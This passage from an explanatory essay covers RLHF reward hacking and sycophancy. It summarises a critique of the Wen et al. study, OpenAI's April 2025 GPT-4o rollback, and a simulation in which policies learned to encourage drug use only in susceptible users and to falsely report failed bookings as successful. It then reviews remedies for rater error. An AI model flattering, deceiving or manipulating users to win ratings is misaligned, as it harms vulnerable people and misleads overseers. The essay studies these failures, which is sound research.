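It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions were never given the passage. The policy was given only about the first 480 tokens, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. Under those conditions, the policy can only learn to give answers that sound right to a reward model that cannot check them. In their reruns of the original set-up, the policy ended up answering "A" or "B" almost every time.

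They reran the experiment with the general reward model. This time they used a newer language model that could read the whole passage, gave the passage to both the policy and the reward model, and asked for the argument before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, since the code cut off about a third of the prompts.

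In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team stands by the claim. They write that they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters with little time cannot check long articles either, and developers with limited computing power commonly cut texts short.

The rise in raters' errors was measured on real people, and the critics did not repeat that part of the study or rerun the other two settings. They also did not have people judge the 28% of answers that their own policy still got wrong. But their rerun suggests that the effect comes more from missing information than from RLHF itself. The effect is still a concern for research proposals, because neither the policy nor the rater can look up whether an experiment will work.

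### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see that its behaviour was wrong, and they changed its system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

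OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better handling of memory, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably added to the shift towards sycophancy.

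OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs data. The data's role before the April update is also unclear. The first account describes thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the second says that the update introduced the extra signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

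The testing before the release is more relevant to whether fresh human feedback can prevent gaming. OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. The test provided everything a refresh of human feedback would, since the judgements were new, came from the people the model served, and concerned its current outputs. The standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.

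Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", although they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed this against users' approval and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking future releases that have behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

The testers spent far longer with the model than a user does before clicking thumbs up or down, and they judged it against a written description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Both differences could explain why they noticed a fault that the users' clicks, which OpenAI had put into the reward, did not show. Human judgement also helped end the episode, since user feedback was among the signals that staff followed over that weekend.

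### Policies that single out susceptible users

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, language models playing the users rated conversations with the latest policy, and the team trained the policy directly on those ratings. Because the feedback was always fresh and there was no separate reward model to become outdated, the experiment comes close to isolating label error.

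The policy started as an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. In another setting, a booking tool always failed and the user could not see the failure. The policy learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error.

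These users were built to be exploitable, but most real users are not exploitable. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to recognise them from the user descriptions and to encourage harmful habits only in them.

The other 98% offer no protection, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose encouraging a harmful habit gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one from anyone else. A policy that encourages everyone loses 0.96 points per user on average. A policy that can tell users apart and encourages only the susceptible ones gains 0.02, and it scores well in every new round of feedback. Tests of average behaviour also miss the problem. The trained policies often scored no worse than the original model on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests.

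The usual safeguards helped only in part. In the therapy-like conversations, harmful behaviour remained common even when ordinary safety datasets made up three quarters of the training data, although this data improved the policies' results on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

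Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. They also note that paid raters are harder to target because a policy normally has no information about the person who will judge its output, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. That protection weakens if raters hold their own conversations with the policy, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, or if the product stores information about its users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without any training on those users' ratings.

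### When taste itself changes

A policy can also change the people who judge it. In one setting, Williams and colleagues simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. They designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The policy learned to leave out the risks, which led more users to go ahead. Their later ratings were honest, but the policy had raised them by changing the users' situation.

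With stories, the slower possibility is that readers get used to what AI systems write. They may tire of a device, as users did of goblins, and a refresh of the human feedback then records a useful correction. But they may instead come to expect the device and find other prose strange. The refresh then records a taste that earlier outputs helped to form, and the reward model and its raters drift together. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that when evaluators and policies adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

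Developers can check for such a change by having raters judge the same kind of pair at intervals, as OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project did. The raters' preferences stayed roughly constant, which is reassuring about closely supervised, paid raters during one project but is little evidence about a public that reads AI prose every day for years. The check would also need a comparison group of raters who have had less exposure to AI prose.

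Even a clear change would be hard to classify. If readers in 2030 sincerely prefer a style that readers in 2020 found bland, their labels accurately report current taste. Whether developers should count them as errors depends on which readers the system is meant to please. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of label error ranges from ordinary mistakes to philosophically difficult questions.

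### What can help raters judge better

Refreshing can work again even if raters remain imperfect. In the worked example, sycophantic replies became rarer with each round once raters preferred them 45% of the time instead of 60%. Several remedies aim for a similar shift, though researchers have measured some better than others.

Giving raters more time is the obvious remedy. Most people take about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so Wen's raters could not have read a whole passage in three minutes. The correct answers in that dataset came from people without a time limit, which shows that careful readers can do the task. However, Wen and colleagues never varied the limit, so their study does not estimate how much extra time would help. More time may also help little if the evidence is missing. The people whose judgements trained their task-specific reward model had no time limit,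 but the model was not given the passage, and the policy trained with it also misled raters.

Access to the evidence improved accuracy in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, which tested a reward model, not people. Accuracy rose from chance to more than 70% when the policy and the reward model could both see the whole passage. For a research proposal, the equivalent might be giving raters the cited papers or the results of a small pilot experiment.

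Asking more people and taking a majority vote helps only if each person is right more often than not, because voting strengthens any mistake that most raters share. If five raters err independently and every item is equally hard, a majority vote reduces an error rate of 31.3%, the figure for programs before training, to 18%. Under the same assumptions, it raises an error rate of 58.5%, the figure for the trained question-answering policy, to 66%.

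Experts start from a lower error rate, and the gap between 75% and 25% in the test by Sharma and colleagues shows how much a judge who always knew the truth could achieve. Real experts fall short of that. Wen's raters still made mistakes despite relevant experience, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem they could not name. Expert judgement also has to influence the decision, and in April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to an A/B test.

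Language models can assist raters by writing critiques, generating test cases, splitting a task into parts or debating each other in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of these aids had not used subtle errors likely to mislead people. Their own attempt at automatic detection shows why this matters. They trained a small classifier, or *probe*, on a model's internal activations to flag incorrect programs. In earlier work, a similar probe had scored 99.3% (where 50% is chance) on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on the policy trained by RLHF.

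Replacing human raters with an LLM judge avoids their fatigue, but the judge's instructions can still lead it to reward inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against judges told to emphasise values such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play those values down. The team had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

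Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change that stops sycophancy from growing is a fixed deduction for agreeing with a false claim. In the worked example the deduction is 0.41 points, which exactly cancels the advantage raters gave to agreement. But applying the deduction requires knowing which claims are false, and the policy may learn to evade the detector that recognises agreement, for example by implying agreement instead of stating it.

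The remaining option is to collect ratings after the consequences are known. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but neither of its accounts reports how well that worked. In the simulated booking task, delayed ratings would penalise the lie, because a traveller who found no ticket at the airport would take back the thumbs-up. But they would not penalise a policy that had talked the traveller out of the trip, because that traveller would never learn that the booking tool was broken.

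Citations already provide a delayed judgement of research ideas, but they take years to accumulate. By the time a developer could use them to update the reward model, the policy that produced those ideas would have changed long before.
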